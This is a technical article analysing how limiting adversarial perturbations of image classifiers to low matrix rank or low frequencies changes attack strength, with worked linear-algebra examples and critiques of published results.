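# Low-rank and low-frequency adversarial perturbations of images: how restricting a perturbation changes its strength

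## How a perturbation's size, rank and frequency content are measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. Perturbations too faint for a person to notice can turn nearly all of a classifier's correct answers on a test set into wrong ones. An unrestricted attacker can change each pixel independently. Researchers have studied what happens when the perturbation must instead have low rank as a matrix of pixels, come from a small fixed family of patterns, or vary only slowly across the image. They do this partly for practical reasons, since a restricted perturbation can take less memory to store and a search over fewer dimensions can need fewer trials. They also want to understand classifiers, and a restriction that leaves an attack strong is a clue to what the classifier is sensitive to. How much strength an attack loses depends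 on how one measures the perturbation's size and on which of several properties "low-rank" refers to.

### The attack problem

A classifier is a function with adjustable parameters θ that takes an image x and returns one score per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss. An attacker keeps θ fixed and uses the input gradient ∇L to change x in a way that raises the loss. This gradient is an array of the same shape as the image, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises with the corresponding pixel value.

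Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task in what has become its usual form:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ in S

Here S is the set of allowed perturbations, usually all those whose size in a stated norm is at most a budget ε. The perturbed image must also remain valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Limiting rank or frequency shrinks S further, and the maximum over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the full set. So if a restricted attack beats an unrestricted one, either the two had different budgets or the unrestricted search did not find its maximum.

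Searches do stop short, because the loss of a neural network has many local maxima. The simplest search takes a single step, x + ε·sign(∇L), which moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats smaller steps and returns to the allowed set after each one:

x ← Π(x + α·sign(∇L))

where α is the step size and Π replaces a point outside the allowed region with the nearest point inside it. The sign belongs to budgets that cap each pixel separately. When the budget caps the total squared change, the step is α·∇L/‖∇L‖ instead, and Π shrinks δ back to length ε if it has grown too long.

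Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, even though the maxima were far apart. They conjectured that no method using only gradients would find much higher losses, but granted that isolated higher maxima might exist. This is decent evidence for using PGD as a yardstick, but a ten-step run may not reach the true maximum, and small differences between two attacks may reflect the optimiser as much as the restriction.

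Some papers look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, instead of fixing a size budget. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) does this, so a restriction that weakens the attack can appear in its experiments as a larger perturbation at the same success rate. With a fixed budget, the same weakening appears as a lower success rate.

PGD needs gradients, which not every attacker can compute. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one by an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one by an attacker with minimal knowledge or none, perhaps only the ability to submit queries. For perturbations, the distinction depends on whether the attacker can compute ∇L. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) further divides black-box attacks into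 score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the model's confidence in its classes, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the predicted label. Much of the interest in small search spaces comes from how many queries black-box attacks need. Guo and colleagues report that a white-box attack on an ImageNet classifier can take as few as ten gradients, while a black-box attack takes 10,000 to 100,000 queries. (ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, which models usually process at 224×224 pixels.)

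### Standard and robust models

A standard model is trained only on clean images, whereas a robust model is trained to resist perturbations, usually by adversarial training, in which each step uses images perturbed against the current model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour images in ten classes. It uses a suite of strong attacks called AutoAttack, which may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. A standard model on the leaderboard has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% robust accuracy, while the top-ranked robust model has 93.68% and 73.71%.

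Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, and a better attack can lower it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of 186 robust models, ranks a model with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack as the most robust on CIFAR-10. RobustBench also counts an attack adapted to that model's design, which lowers its accuracy to 73.10% and its rank to second. Robust models also have lower clean accuracy than standard models of the same or closely related architecture. The average gap ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across the four combinations of dataset and perturbation budget that Bunzel examined.

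*Low-Rank Adversarial PGD Attack* (Savostianova, Zangrando and Tudisco, 2024), a central work on rank-limited attacks, defines robust accuracy differently, as the share of images whose predicted label the attack leaves unchanged, even if that label was wrong to begin with. For a robust model that misclassifies many clean images, this can give a noticeably higher figure than the usual definition, so the paper's percentages are not comparable with leaderboard percentages. Comparisons between attacks within the paper's own tables are unaffected.

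### Three norms and the singular values

A two-by-two-pixel perturbation might have rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), in units of 1/255. Its ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel value, is 5. Its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, about 7.07.

The third norm uses the singular value decomposition. Any matrix A factors as A = UΣVᵀ, where U and V each have perpendicular unit vectors as columns, and Σ is zero except for non-negative numbers σ1 ≥ σ2 ≥ ... on its diagonal, called the singular values. A is therefore a sum of layers σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the i-th columns of U and V. Each layer is a column times a row, so its rows are all multiples of the same row. The rank of A is the number of non-zero singular values. The tiny perturbation has σ1 = √45 ≈ 6.71 and σ2 = √5 ≈ 2.24, so its rank is two. Its first layer has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5),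 and its second has rows (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

The squared singular values add up to 45 + 5 = 50, the same total as the squared pixel changes. The two totals are equal for every matrix, so we can calculate the share of a perturbation's energy (its squared ℓ2 norm) in its leading layers. Here the first layer contains 90% of the energy. Keeping only the first r layers gives the closest matrix of rank at most r in the ℓ2 norm.

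The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, here 4√5 ≈ 8.94. For a matrix of rank k, it lies between the ℓ2 norm, which it equals when k = 1, and √k times the ℓ2 norm, which it equals when all k singular values are the same. In a 32×32 channel, the ratio of the nuclear norm to the ℓ2 norm can therefore range from 1 to √32 ≈ 5.66.

That range matters a great deal for comparisons. Suppose an attacker keeps only the leading layer of the tiny perturbation and enlarges it to fill the budget. The layer can grow by only 5% if the budget is the original's ℓ2 norm, but by a third if the budget is the original's nuclear norm, which makes its ℓ2 norm 26% larger than the original's. Matching nuclear norms therefore allows a low-rank attacker a larger ℓ2 norm, and this advantage is greatest when the perturbation it is compared with has equal singular values. Savostianova and colleagues report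 results under both budgets. They average the nuclear norm over the three colour channels, so their values are a third of the sum over channels.

The pixel-based norms can also rank the same perturbations differently by size. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a perturbation that changes all of them by 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. The usual ℓ2 budget on that dataset is only 0.5, but it allows a single value to change by half its full range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Bunzel calls the ℓ2 budget the weaker threat, and the mean robust accuracies are consistent with this, at 76.36% for the models trained and tested at ℓ2 0.5 and 53.44% for those at ℓ∞ 8/255.

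### Frequency and the cosine transform

Frequency describes how fast a pattern varies across the image. The discrete cosine transform, the same tool that JPEG compression uses, rewrites a d×d channel X as a weighted sum of d² cosine patterns. In the form that Guo and colleagues use, the weight of the pattern with vertical frequency j and horizontal frequency k is

V(j, k) = cⱼ cₖ Σₘ Σₙ X(m, n) · cos(π(m + ½)j/d) · cos(π(n + ½)k/d)

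with all indices running from 0 to d − 1, c₀ = √(1/d) and every other c equal to √(2/d). These constants make the transform preserve the ℓ2 norm. For the tiny perturbation the weights are 6 and 1 in the top row, −3 and 2 in the bottom row, and their squares again add up to 50. The 6 belongs to the constant pattern, the −3 to the contrast between the upper and lower row, the 1 to the contrast between left and right, and the 2 to a checkerboard. Keeping only the constant pattern retains 36/50 or 72% of the energy. The leading singular layer, also a single pattern, retained 90%, because singular value decomposition fits its patterns to the matrix in hand while the cosine patterns are the same for every image.

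A low-frequency subspace consists of all perturbations whose weights are zero outside the lowest n×n frequencies, so it has n² dimensions per channel. The restriction called "low-frequency" can be far tighter in one paper than in another. Guo and colleagues often take n = 28 for a 224×224 image, which leaves 2,352 of 150,528 dimensions, or one in 64. *GSBA$^K$* (2025), a paper on a black-box attack, uses n = 56, which leaves 9,408 dimensions, or one in 16. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) divides the frequencies into 64 bands and calls bands 0 to 32 low, which is about half of them.

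Maiya and colleagues run PGD inside a frequency band by transforming the gradient to the frequency domain, setting the weights outside the band to zero, transforming back and taking the step. The result stays in the band under an ℓ2 budget but not entirely under an ℓ∞ budget, because the sign function used in the ℓ∞ step turns a smooth wave into a square one, whose sharp edges contain high frequencies.

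Replacing each entry of a perturbation with its sign can also raise its rank. A 32×32 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is i − j has rank two, but the matrix of its signs has rank 32. Clipping the perturbed image to the valid pixel range can have a similar but smaller effect. A stated rank or frequency band therefore describes the perturbation before these operations, and the change that reaches the model may meet the limit only approximately.

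### Three restrictions under one name

Papers use "low-rank" or "low-dimensional" for three different properties, and a perturbation can have any one of them without the others.

Matrix rank is measured separately for each colour channel of a single perturbation. Savostianova and colleagues add the condition rank(δ) ≤ r to the attack problem and enforce it by writing each channel as a product of two thin matrices. They state the limit as relative rank, a percentage of the largest rank the image size allows, so 10% for a 32×32 channel means rank three. The attacker can still choose different row and column patterns for each image.

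Subspace dimension is a property of a family of perturbations chosen in advance. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) treats the image as one long vector and limits the attacker to a k-dimensional subspace of pixel space. When k is 1, the attacker has a single pattern for all images and can only scale it. The low-frequency subspace is another example. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) draws a random subspace for each test image, without regard to the image or its gradient, and restricts PGD to that subspace. A subspace chosen in advance can be perpendicular to the gradient at some image, in which case, as Dohmatob and colleagues point out, moving within it brings that image no closer to the boundary. A rank limit never blocks the attacker so completely, because the leading singular layer of the gradient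 is itself a rank-one perturbation and always raises the loss to first order.

Gradient span is the number of dimensions that a model's gradients, or the perturbations an attacker computes from them, jointly occupy. It can be measured over many images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) computed the smallest fooling perturbation for each of many images, scaled each to unit length and made them the columns of a matrix. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the columns are parallel, so the matrix has rank one. For the deep network tested, the singular values fell off much faster than those of a matrix of random directions, which suggests that a few directions matter for many images. Because each column is a whole perturbation, these singular values don't show whether any single perturbation has low rank when arranged as an image.

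Liu and colleagues use all three ideas in one argument. They approximate a model with C classes as linear near one image. The smallest perturbation that changes the answer is then a multiple of the difference between two score gradients, so it lies in the span of the C score gradients, which has at most C dimensions. They conclude from this that the perturbation is "inherently low-rank". They also measure the singular values of perturbations channel by channel and build an attack that searches in a learned subspace. The bound on the span is correct, but it does not limit the matrix rank. For example, a linear two-class model can have weights that are nonzero only along the diagonal of a 32×32 image. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the span has one dimension, but the best perturbation is a diagonal matrix of rank 32. The bound also does not apply to a whole PGD run, because a neural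 network's score gradients change as the image changes, and each step may have a different C-dimensional space.

Another measure, easily confused with gradient span, is the number of mutually perpendicular perturbations that raise the loss on one image. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a search for as many of these as possible, each with ℓ2 norm at most ε and each raising the loss by at least γ to first order. If g is the gradient, at most (ε‖g‖/γ)² such perturbations can exist. Placing them all at the same angle to g attains this number, up to rounding, as long as it does not exceed the number of pixel values. An attacker whose budget is seven times the minimum needed to raise the loss by γ can therefore find 49 perpendicular directions even in a linear model, where the gradient span has dimension one. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports over 50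 perpendicular directions under an ℓ∞ budget for 30% of test points on a standard ImageNet model. That count depends on the size of the budget as well as on the model, and it is compatible with a small gradient span.

### Why a rank limit is not a subspace

Matrices of rank at most r do not form a subspace, because the sum of two of them can have rank greater than r. Two matrices of rank one usually add up to a matrix of rank two, and a diagonal line of 32 pixels, which has rank 32, is the sum of 32 single-pixel matrices of rank one. Single-pixel changes each have rank one and together span pixel space, so the only subspace that contains every rank-one perturbation is the full space.

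The set of matrices of rank at most r is curved. For two-by-two matrices with entries a, b, c, d, rank at most one means ad − bc = 0, which describes a three-dimensional cone in four-dimensional space. The N×M matrices of rank exactly r form a smooth surface of dimension r(N + M − r), according to *Low-rank matrix completion by Riemannian optimization* (2012). This formula counts the free numbers in the singular value decomposition. Choosing r perpendicular unit vectors with N entries for the column patterns gives Nr − r(r + 1)/2, the row patterns give Mr − r(r + 1)/2, and the singular values add r. *Efficient Generative Modeling with Unitary Matrix Product States Using Riemannian Optimization* (2026) states that the set has sharp points where the rank drops below r. The zero perturbation, where many attacks begin, is one of them. Away from these points, the set looks flat at close range.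 The directions that stay on the surface to first order form its tangent space. At UΣVᵀ, this consists of all matrices UBᵀ + CVᵀ, with B and C arbitrary, according to *Rank-Optimal Sample Complexity of Riemannian Gauss-Newton for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2026). Because the tangent space depends on U and V, the directions open to an attacker change as the perturbation changes.

A rank-three perturbation of a 32×32 channel has 3 × (32 + 32 − 3) = 183 degrees of freedom, compared with 1,024 for an unrestricted one. Storing it as two thin factors takes slightly more numbers, 3 × (32 + 32) = 192, because different pairs of factors can have the same product. At rank 16 the factors take 1,024 numbers, as many as the full channel, so storing them saves no memory, even though the perturbation has only 768 degrees of freedom.

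A limit on relative rank is less strict than its percentage suggests. In a square channel, a relative rank of 10% leaves about 19% of the degrees of freedom, and a relative rank of 50% leaves 75%. A low-frequency subspace with n = 28 leaves 1.6% of the dimensions of a 224×224 image. Comparing a 10% rank limit with a frequency limit by their nominal values would be quite misleading, especially because low-rank perturbations form a curved set that can adapt to each image's gradient, whereas the low-frequency subspace is fixed.

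### How rank relates to frequency

Restricting a perturbation to low frequencies also limits its rank, but the converse is false. A channel built from the lowest n×n cosine patterns is a product PWPᵀ, where the n columns of P are the lowest-frequency cosine waves and W is the n×n matrix of weights, so its rank is at most n. The same reasoning applies to perturbations drawn on a coarse grid and enlarged. *DUNE* (Cho, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a method for protecting portraits against face-swapping software, enlarges a 96×96 grid to 256×256 by interpolation, so the result has rank at most 96.

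A low-rank perturbation need not be low-frequency. A one-pixel checkerboard has rank one, because it is the column (+1, −1, +1, ...) multiplied by the same pattern as a row. Yet in a 32×32 channel, about 66% of its energy falls on the single highest cosine pattern, and the lowest 16×16 patterns together hold less than 0.1%. Every individual cosine pattern has rank one, whatever its frequency. A diagonal line has full rank, with 32 equal singular values, and its energy is spread evenly from the lowest frequencies to the highest. Keeping only the lowest 8×8 frequencies turns the line into a soft diagonal band of rank eight, which is smoother than the checkerboard but has eight times its rank.

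| Pattern in a 32×32 channel | Matrix rank | Frequency content | Nuclear norm ÷ ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 1 | lowest pattern only | 1 |
| Horizontal line, one pixel thick | 1 | all vertical frequencies | 1 |
| One-pixel checkerboard | 1 | nearly all high | 1 |
| Diagonal line | 32 | spread evenly, low to high | 5.66 |
| Diagonal line, lowest 8×8 patterns only | 8 | low only | 2.83 |

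Turning a horizontal line by 45 degrees raises its rank from one to 32. Rank depends on how well a pattern lines up with the rows and columns of the pixel grid, not on how smooth it is. Cho and colleagues prove more generally that, for r smaller than n, neither the set of matrices of rank at most r nor the subspace of enlarged n×n grids contains the other. Their proposition assumes only that the enlarging matrix has linearly independent columns. The n lowest-frequency cosine waves are also linearly independent, so the result applies to low-frequency subspaces too.

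Savostianova and colleagues refer to singular values as frequencies and describe a nuclear-norm budget as a limit in the spectral domain. The checkerboard shows that singular values are not frequencies, but there is some evidence that the two are related in the perturbations PGD tends to produce. Cho and colleagues decomposed PGD perturbations of 1,000 face portraits at 512×512 pixels and found that layers with smaller singular values contained a larger proportion of high frequencies. After the leading 11 layers were removed, the remainder had 88.4% as much high-frequency energy as the whole perturbation. In a separate test at 256×256 pixels, cutting each channel back to rank 11 after every gradient step reduced the high-frequency share of the energy from 52.6% to 21.7%. These perturbations targeted face-recognition models, so the figures may not carry over to classifiers of everyday objects.

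## What a rank limit costs an attack when the model is treated as linear

If a classifier's loss were a linear function of the pixels, basic matrix algebra would give exactly how much a rank limit weakens an attack. Real losses are nonlinear, but the linear approximation is good for small enough perturbations and gives predictions to compare with the measurements.

### The best perturbation of rank r

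Take a single colour channel and arrange its input gradient as a matrix G. To first order, a perturbation δ raises the loss by the inner product of the two matrices:

⟨G, δ⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ G(i, j) · δ(i, j)

Suppose the budget is an ℓ2 norm of τ. Without a rank limit, the best perturbation is the gradient itself, scaled to length τ, and the loss rises by τ‖G‖. If σ1, σ2, ... are the singular values of G, this equals τ√(σ1² + σ2² + ...). With a limit of rank r, the best perturbation is the sum of the first r singular layers of G, again scaled to length τ, and the gain is

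τ√(σ1² + ... + σr²)

To prove this, let D be any matrix of rank at most r and ℓ2 norm one. The multiple of D closest to G is ⟨G, D⟩D, and its squared distance from G is ‖G‖² − ⟨G, D⟩². By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank at most r is closer to G than the sum of G's first r layers, whose squared distance from G is the sum of the remaining σᵢ². So ⟨G, D⟩² is at most σ1² + ... + σr², and the rescaled truncated gradient reaches this bound. *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization* (Recht, Fazel and Parrilo, 2007) states the theorem for image compression.

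The fraction of strength that the attack keeps is therefore the square root of the share of gradient energy in the top r layers. Because of the square root, discarding 10% of the energy reduces the strength by only about 5%. The top r of R singular values always account for at least r/R of the energy, so the attack keeps at least √(r/R) of its strength. For rank three in a 32×32 channel, this minimum is 31%, and the attack reaches it only if all 32 singular values of the gradient are equal.

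If an attacker truncates the gradient without rescaling it to use the full ℓ2 budget, the attack keeps only a fraction of its full-rank strength equal to the energy share, instead of the square root of that share. In a colour image, the three channels share one ℓ2 budget. The best attack truncates each channel's gradient to rank r and scales all three by the same factor, so a channel with a stronger gradient receives more of the budget.

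For example, let G have singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. Its energy is 16 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 22, so at τ = 1 the full attack raises the loss by √22 ≈ 4.69. The best rank-one perturbation raises it by 4, or 85% as much, and the best rank-two perturbation by √20 ≈ 4.47, or 95%. Truncating the full attack to rank one without rescaling would keep 16/22, or 73%, of its loss increase.

### From loss to misclassification

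A weaker attack may still fool just as many images. In the linear model of Liu and colleagues, the smallest perturbation that changes the answer has length m/‖w‖. The margin m is the correct class's score minus that of its nearest rival, and w is the difference between the two classes' score gradients. If the perturbation's rank is limited to r, the smallest length becomes m/√(σ1² + ... + σr²), where σ1, ..., σr are the r largest singular values of w.

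With the example's singular values and a budget of 0.5, the full attack closes margins up to 2.35 and the rank-one attack closes margins up to 2.0. The rank limit therefore protects only images whose margins lie between the two. On a standard model, the usual budget is often several times what an attack needs, so a large loss of strength may barely change accuracy under attack.

With more than two classes, the rank limit can also change which other class is easiest to reach. Liu and colleagues target the class with the second-highest score, but the easiest target is the class with the smallest ratio of margin to attainable gain. As r falls, a class whose w has its energy concentrated in a few layers becomes easier to reach relative to the others.

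### Other budgets

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for any norm, the largest first-order gain is the budget times the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm of G is the largest value of ⟨G, D⟩ over all D of norm at most one. Recht and colleagues show that the ℓ2 norm is its own dual and that the nuclear norm is dual to the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. The ℓ∞ norm is dual to the sum of absolute values. More recent work on robust training, such as *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), also relies on this relation between the gain and the dual norm.

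| Norm that the budget caps at 1 | Best perturbation | First-order gain | Rank of the best perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | G/‖G‖ | √(σ1² + σ2² + ...) | same as G |
| Nuclear | u1v1ᵀ | σ1 | 1 |
| Spectral | UVᵀ | σ1 + σ2 + ... | same as G |
| ℓ∞ | sign(G) | sum of all \|G(i, j)\| | from 1 to full |

Under a nuclear-norm budget, a rank limit does not weaken the attack, because the best perturbation already has rank one. Each unit of nuclear norm adds less gain when it goes to any singular component of the gradient other than the first. In the example, with a nuclear-norm budget of 1, the rank-one perturbation gains 4. A perturbation shaped like the full gradient must be divided by the gradient's nuclear norm of 8, so it gains 22/8 = 2.75. Truncating the gradient to rank two or three gives gains of 3.33 and 3. Kazemi, Kerdreux and Wang (2022) use the rank-one solution as the basic step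 of an attack in *Minimally Distorted Structured Adversarial Attacks*.

The rank-one perturbation is 15% weaker than the gradient-shaped one when the two have equal ℓ2 norm, and 45% stronger when they have equal nuclear norm. Both comparisons use the same gradient and the same two shapes, and differ only in which norm is held equal.

A spectral budget has the opposite effect because it caps each rank-one layer of the perturbation separately, so the attacker should use every layer at full strength. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) gives this solution in explaining Muon, an optimiser that updates a network's weight matrices. The best gain for a rank-r attack under this budget is σ1 + ... + σr, so rank one keeps 4/8, or half, of the full strength in the example.

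Savostianova and colleagues found that their low-rank attacks beat full-rank PGD at equal nuclear norm, and that lower ranks tended to do better than higher ones. They attribute this to low-rank perturbations concentrating on the more sensitive parts of the singular spectrum. That describes the rank-one optimum fairly, but the advantage doesn't depend on any special property of the model. Per unit of nuclear norm, a truncated gradient gains (σ1² + ... + σr²)/(σ1 + ... + σr). This is an average of the first r singular values, weighted toward the larger ones, so adding a smaller one can only lower it, even if the gradient is pure noise. A limit of 50% relative rank still permits every rank-one perturbation, so an ideal search could not do worse there than at 10%. A decline with rank therefore suggests that the search was not finding the best perturbation for a nuclear-norm budget.

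Savostianova and colleagues average the nuclear norm over the three colour channels. Under that constraint, the optimal attack on a linear model uses the whole budget on only the leading layer of the channel with the largest σ1.

### The ℓ∞ budget

An ℓ∞ budget has no comparable formula in terms of singular values. The best unrestricted perturbation is ε·sign(G), whose rank can be lower or higher than that of G. If every entry of G is positive, this perturbation brightens every pixel by ε and has rank one, even if G has full rank.

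*Sign rank versus VC dimension* (Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) studies the smallest rank that a matrix with a given sign pattern can have. One of its examples is the matrix with +1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else. For a 32×32 channel, this matrix has rank 32, but some matrix of rank three has the same signs. The strongest ℓ∞ perturbation against a linear model takes its signs from the gradient, so it can have full rank even when the gradient has rank three.

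Even then, a rank limit may weaken the attack only slightly. Suppose the gradient is that same ±1 matrix. The full-rank optimum gains 1,024 per unit of ε, one from each entry. Darkening every pixel equally has rank one. It gains on the 992 entries off the diagonal and loses on the 32 along it, for a total of 960, or 94% of the optimum. Finding the best rank-one perturbation for an arbitrary gradient G means choosing a sign for every row and every column so that their products agree with G as much as possible. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently.

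### How much strength white noise would keep

Finding that an attack is nearly as strong at half rank as at full rank suggests low-rank structure in the gradient only if the attack would lose more strength if the gradient had no structure. A natural baseline is white noise, a matrix whose entries are independent draws with mean zero and equal variance.

The singular values of a large square white-noise matrix follow the quarter-circle law. In the form that *Around the circular law* (2011) gives, one divides an n×n matrix with entries of variance one by √n. As n grows, the distribution of its singular values approaches the density √(4 − x²)/π on the interval from 0 to 2. The energy shares follow by integration. Writing x = 2cos(φ/2), with φ between 0 and π, the fraction q of singular values above x and their share E of the energy are

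q = (φ − sin φ)/π

E = (2φ − sin 2φ)/(2π)

For the top 10%, the first equation gives φ ≈ 1.27, and the second then gives E ≈ 0.31. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attack keeps a fraction √E of its strength.

| Relative rank | Energy in the top layers, white noise | Strength kept, white noise | Least strength any gradient could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 56% | 32% |
| 20% | 54% | 73% | 45% |
| 30% | 70% | 84% | 55% |
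| 40% | 81% | 90% | 63% |
| 50% | 89% | 95% | 71% |

These are limits for large matrices, so a 32×32 channel follows them only roughly.

At half rank, a gradient of pure noise would lose only about 5% of its strength, equivalent to cutting a full-rank attacker's budget from 0.5 to 0.47. The small differences in robust accuracy that Savostianova and colleagues measured between half-rank and full-rank attacks at equal ℓ2 norm are therefore not evidence of special low-rank structure. A relative rank of 10% would be a much better test, since noise would keep only 56% of its strength. The test could compare the 10% attack at a budget of 0.5 with full-rank PGD at 0.28. If the low-rank attack did clearly better, the gradients would probably have more energy in their top layers than noise does.

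Noise keeps this much strength because its singular values are unequal and the attacker picks the rank-one layers after seeing the gradient. A 10% rank limit leaves about 19% of the degrees of freedom. A random subspace with 19% of the dimensions, chosen before seeing the gradient, would typically keep only √0.19, or about 44%, of the strength.

If the gradient were pure noise, a rank-one attack would be about 1.7 times as strong as the full-rank attack at equal nuclear norm, a larger advantage than in the example with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1. The quarter-circle distribution has a mean square of 1 and a mean of 8/(3π) ≈ 0.85, from the moment formula in *Applications of Large Random Matrices in Communications Engineering* (2013). A gradient-shaped perturbation therefore gains 1/0.85 ≈ 1.18 per unit of nuclear norm, while the leading layer alone gains 2.

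One result from Liu and colleagues does exceed the baseline. They computed perturbations for 1,000 images with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, and reconstructed them from the top 20% of singular values. The median ℓ2 norm rose from 2.27 to 2.44. Truncation alone can only shrink a perturbation, so they presumably enlarged the truncated versions until they worked again. In a linear model, this 7% increase would mean that the top 20% of layers held about 87% of the energy, compared with 54% for noise. At 54%, the median would have risen to about 3.1. The estimate is rough because it uses a ratio of medians and assumes linearity, but it suggests that the perturbations' energy is more concentrated in the leading layers than that of noise.

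A pattern built only from low frequencies has low rank, so a smooth gradient would also exceed the baseline, and exceeding it does not identify the cause. A low-rank attack can also be weak even when the gradient has clear low-rank structure. *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) illustrates a method for removing noise with a 100×100 matrix made of white noise plus a rank-two signal. Two singular values, at about 2.3 and 2.9, lie above the noise's upper edge of 2, but the corresponding layers hold only about an eighth of the total energy. If the matrix were a gradient, a rank-two attack would keep about 35% of the full strength.

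### Where the linear model fails

The first-order formula is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that higher-order terms may dominate for finite ones, but in their experiments the average size of the gradient closely tracked adversarial vulnerability, and they conclude that the first-order term matters most in practice. This supports using the linear model as a first guess, but it is weaker support for predictions about rank, because those also depend on how the gradient's energy is divided among its layers.

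Curvature can make those predictions badly wrong. Suppose the gradient has rank one, but the loss also contains a term proportional to ⟨H, δ⟩², where H is a diagonal line in a 32×32 channel. The linear formula predicts that a rank-one limit does not weaken the attack. But if the squared term dominates, the best perturbation is the diagonal line, and a rank-one perturbation of the same ℓ2 norm can increase the loss by only 1/32 as much. If instead the gradient were the diagonal line and H had rank one, the linear formula would greatly overstate how much the limit weakens the attack.

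In a linear model one step reaches the optimum, whereas PGD takes several because the gradient changes along the way. Many networks use piecewise linear activation functions, so their scores are linear within a region of image space and the gradient jumps at the region's edge. Liu and colleagues describe the resulting gradients as noisy, with sharp local fluctuations. The energy shares at the original image may therefore be poor predictors of those at later steps. Iteration can also raise the rank, since the sum of ten rank-one steps can have rank ten. An attacker who needs rank one must truncate again, which discards some of the progress, or search directly over the factors of a low-rank matrix.

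The last problem is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows how much this can matter for an ℓ1 budget, which caps the sum of absolute pixel changes. Without the pixel limits, the best linear attack changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, so it has rank one. But a common ℓ1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12, and no pixel value can move by more than 1. With the limits, the best linear attack moves the values with the largest gradients to the end of their range, one after another, until it reaches the budget. For an image of uniformly random pixel values, it changes at least 18.5 of them on average. These can lie anywhere in the image, so the rank can be well above one.

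Croce and Hein point out that the effect is smaller for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, whose usual budgets are much lower. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each value by only about 2/255, so clipping mostly affects pixels that are almost black or white. An unrestricted attacker can leave those pixels alone and use the budget on others, but a rank-limited attacker has less freedom to do so because each layer extends over whole rows and columns.

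Clipping can also hinder gradient descent. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains that when the clipping is part of the function being optimised, the derivative with respect to a clipped pixel is zero, so the gradient gives no indication that moving the pixel back would help. Savostianova and colleagues clip inside the loss, but they optimise the two thin factors instead of the pixels. Each entry of a factor affects an entire row or column, so it still receives a gradient from the pixels there that are within range.

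## Whether ordinary adversarial perturbations are already low-rank

If PGD already produced low-rank perturbations, a rank limit would barely weaken it. But an ordinary perturbation, read as a matrix of pixels, seems to have a few large singular values and a long tail of smaller ones that holds most of the energy. The best evidence for this tail comes from face-recognition models, so classifiers of everyday objects may differ. Savostianova et al. and Liu et al. both argue that ordinary perturbations are approximately low-rank, and both build attacks on that idea. Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that a model's gradients at one image span few dimensions, and that there are often low-rank perturbations that work about as well as ordinary ones.

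### The proof from the Jacobian

Liu and colleagues' proof concerns the Jacobian, the matrix J whose rows are the gradients of a model's C class scores. In their linear model, the smallest successful perturbation is a multiple of the difference between two of these rows, because any part perpendicular to that difference would add length without reducing the gap between the two scores. The perturbation therefore lies in the span of the rows, which has at most C dimensions.

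The same bound applies to the gradient at each PGD step, because by the chain rule that gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of J. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the weights sum to zero, so the gradient is a combination of differences between rows and the bound falls to C − 1, which is nine for CIFAR-10.

Perturbations that span a low-dimensional subspace can still have high matrix rank, as in the earlier example of a diagonal pattern. On ImageNet, the bound of 1,000 would be too loose to matter even if it applied to matrix rank, because a 224×224 channel has rank at most 224.

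The difference between low matrix rank and a small span affects how perturbations can be stored. Liu and colleagues propose storing each perturbation in adversarial training as two thin matrices per channel, and they justify this by the bound on gradient steps. Thin matrices save memory only if the matrix rank is low. With a small span, the attacker could instead store C weights, but would need the Jacobian to turn them back into an image.

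The bound on the span is looser over a full attack because the Jacobian changes from step to step. Ten ℓ2 steps on a CIFAR-10 model may span up to 90 dimensions instead of 9, and a hundred steps up to 900.

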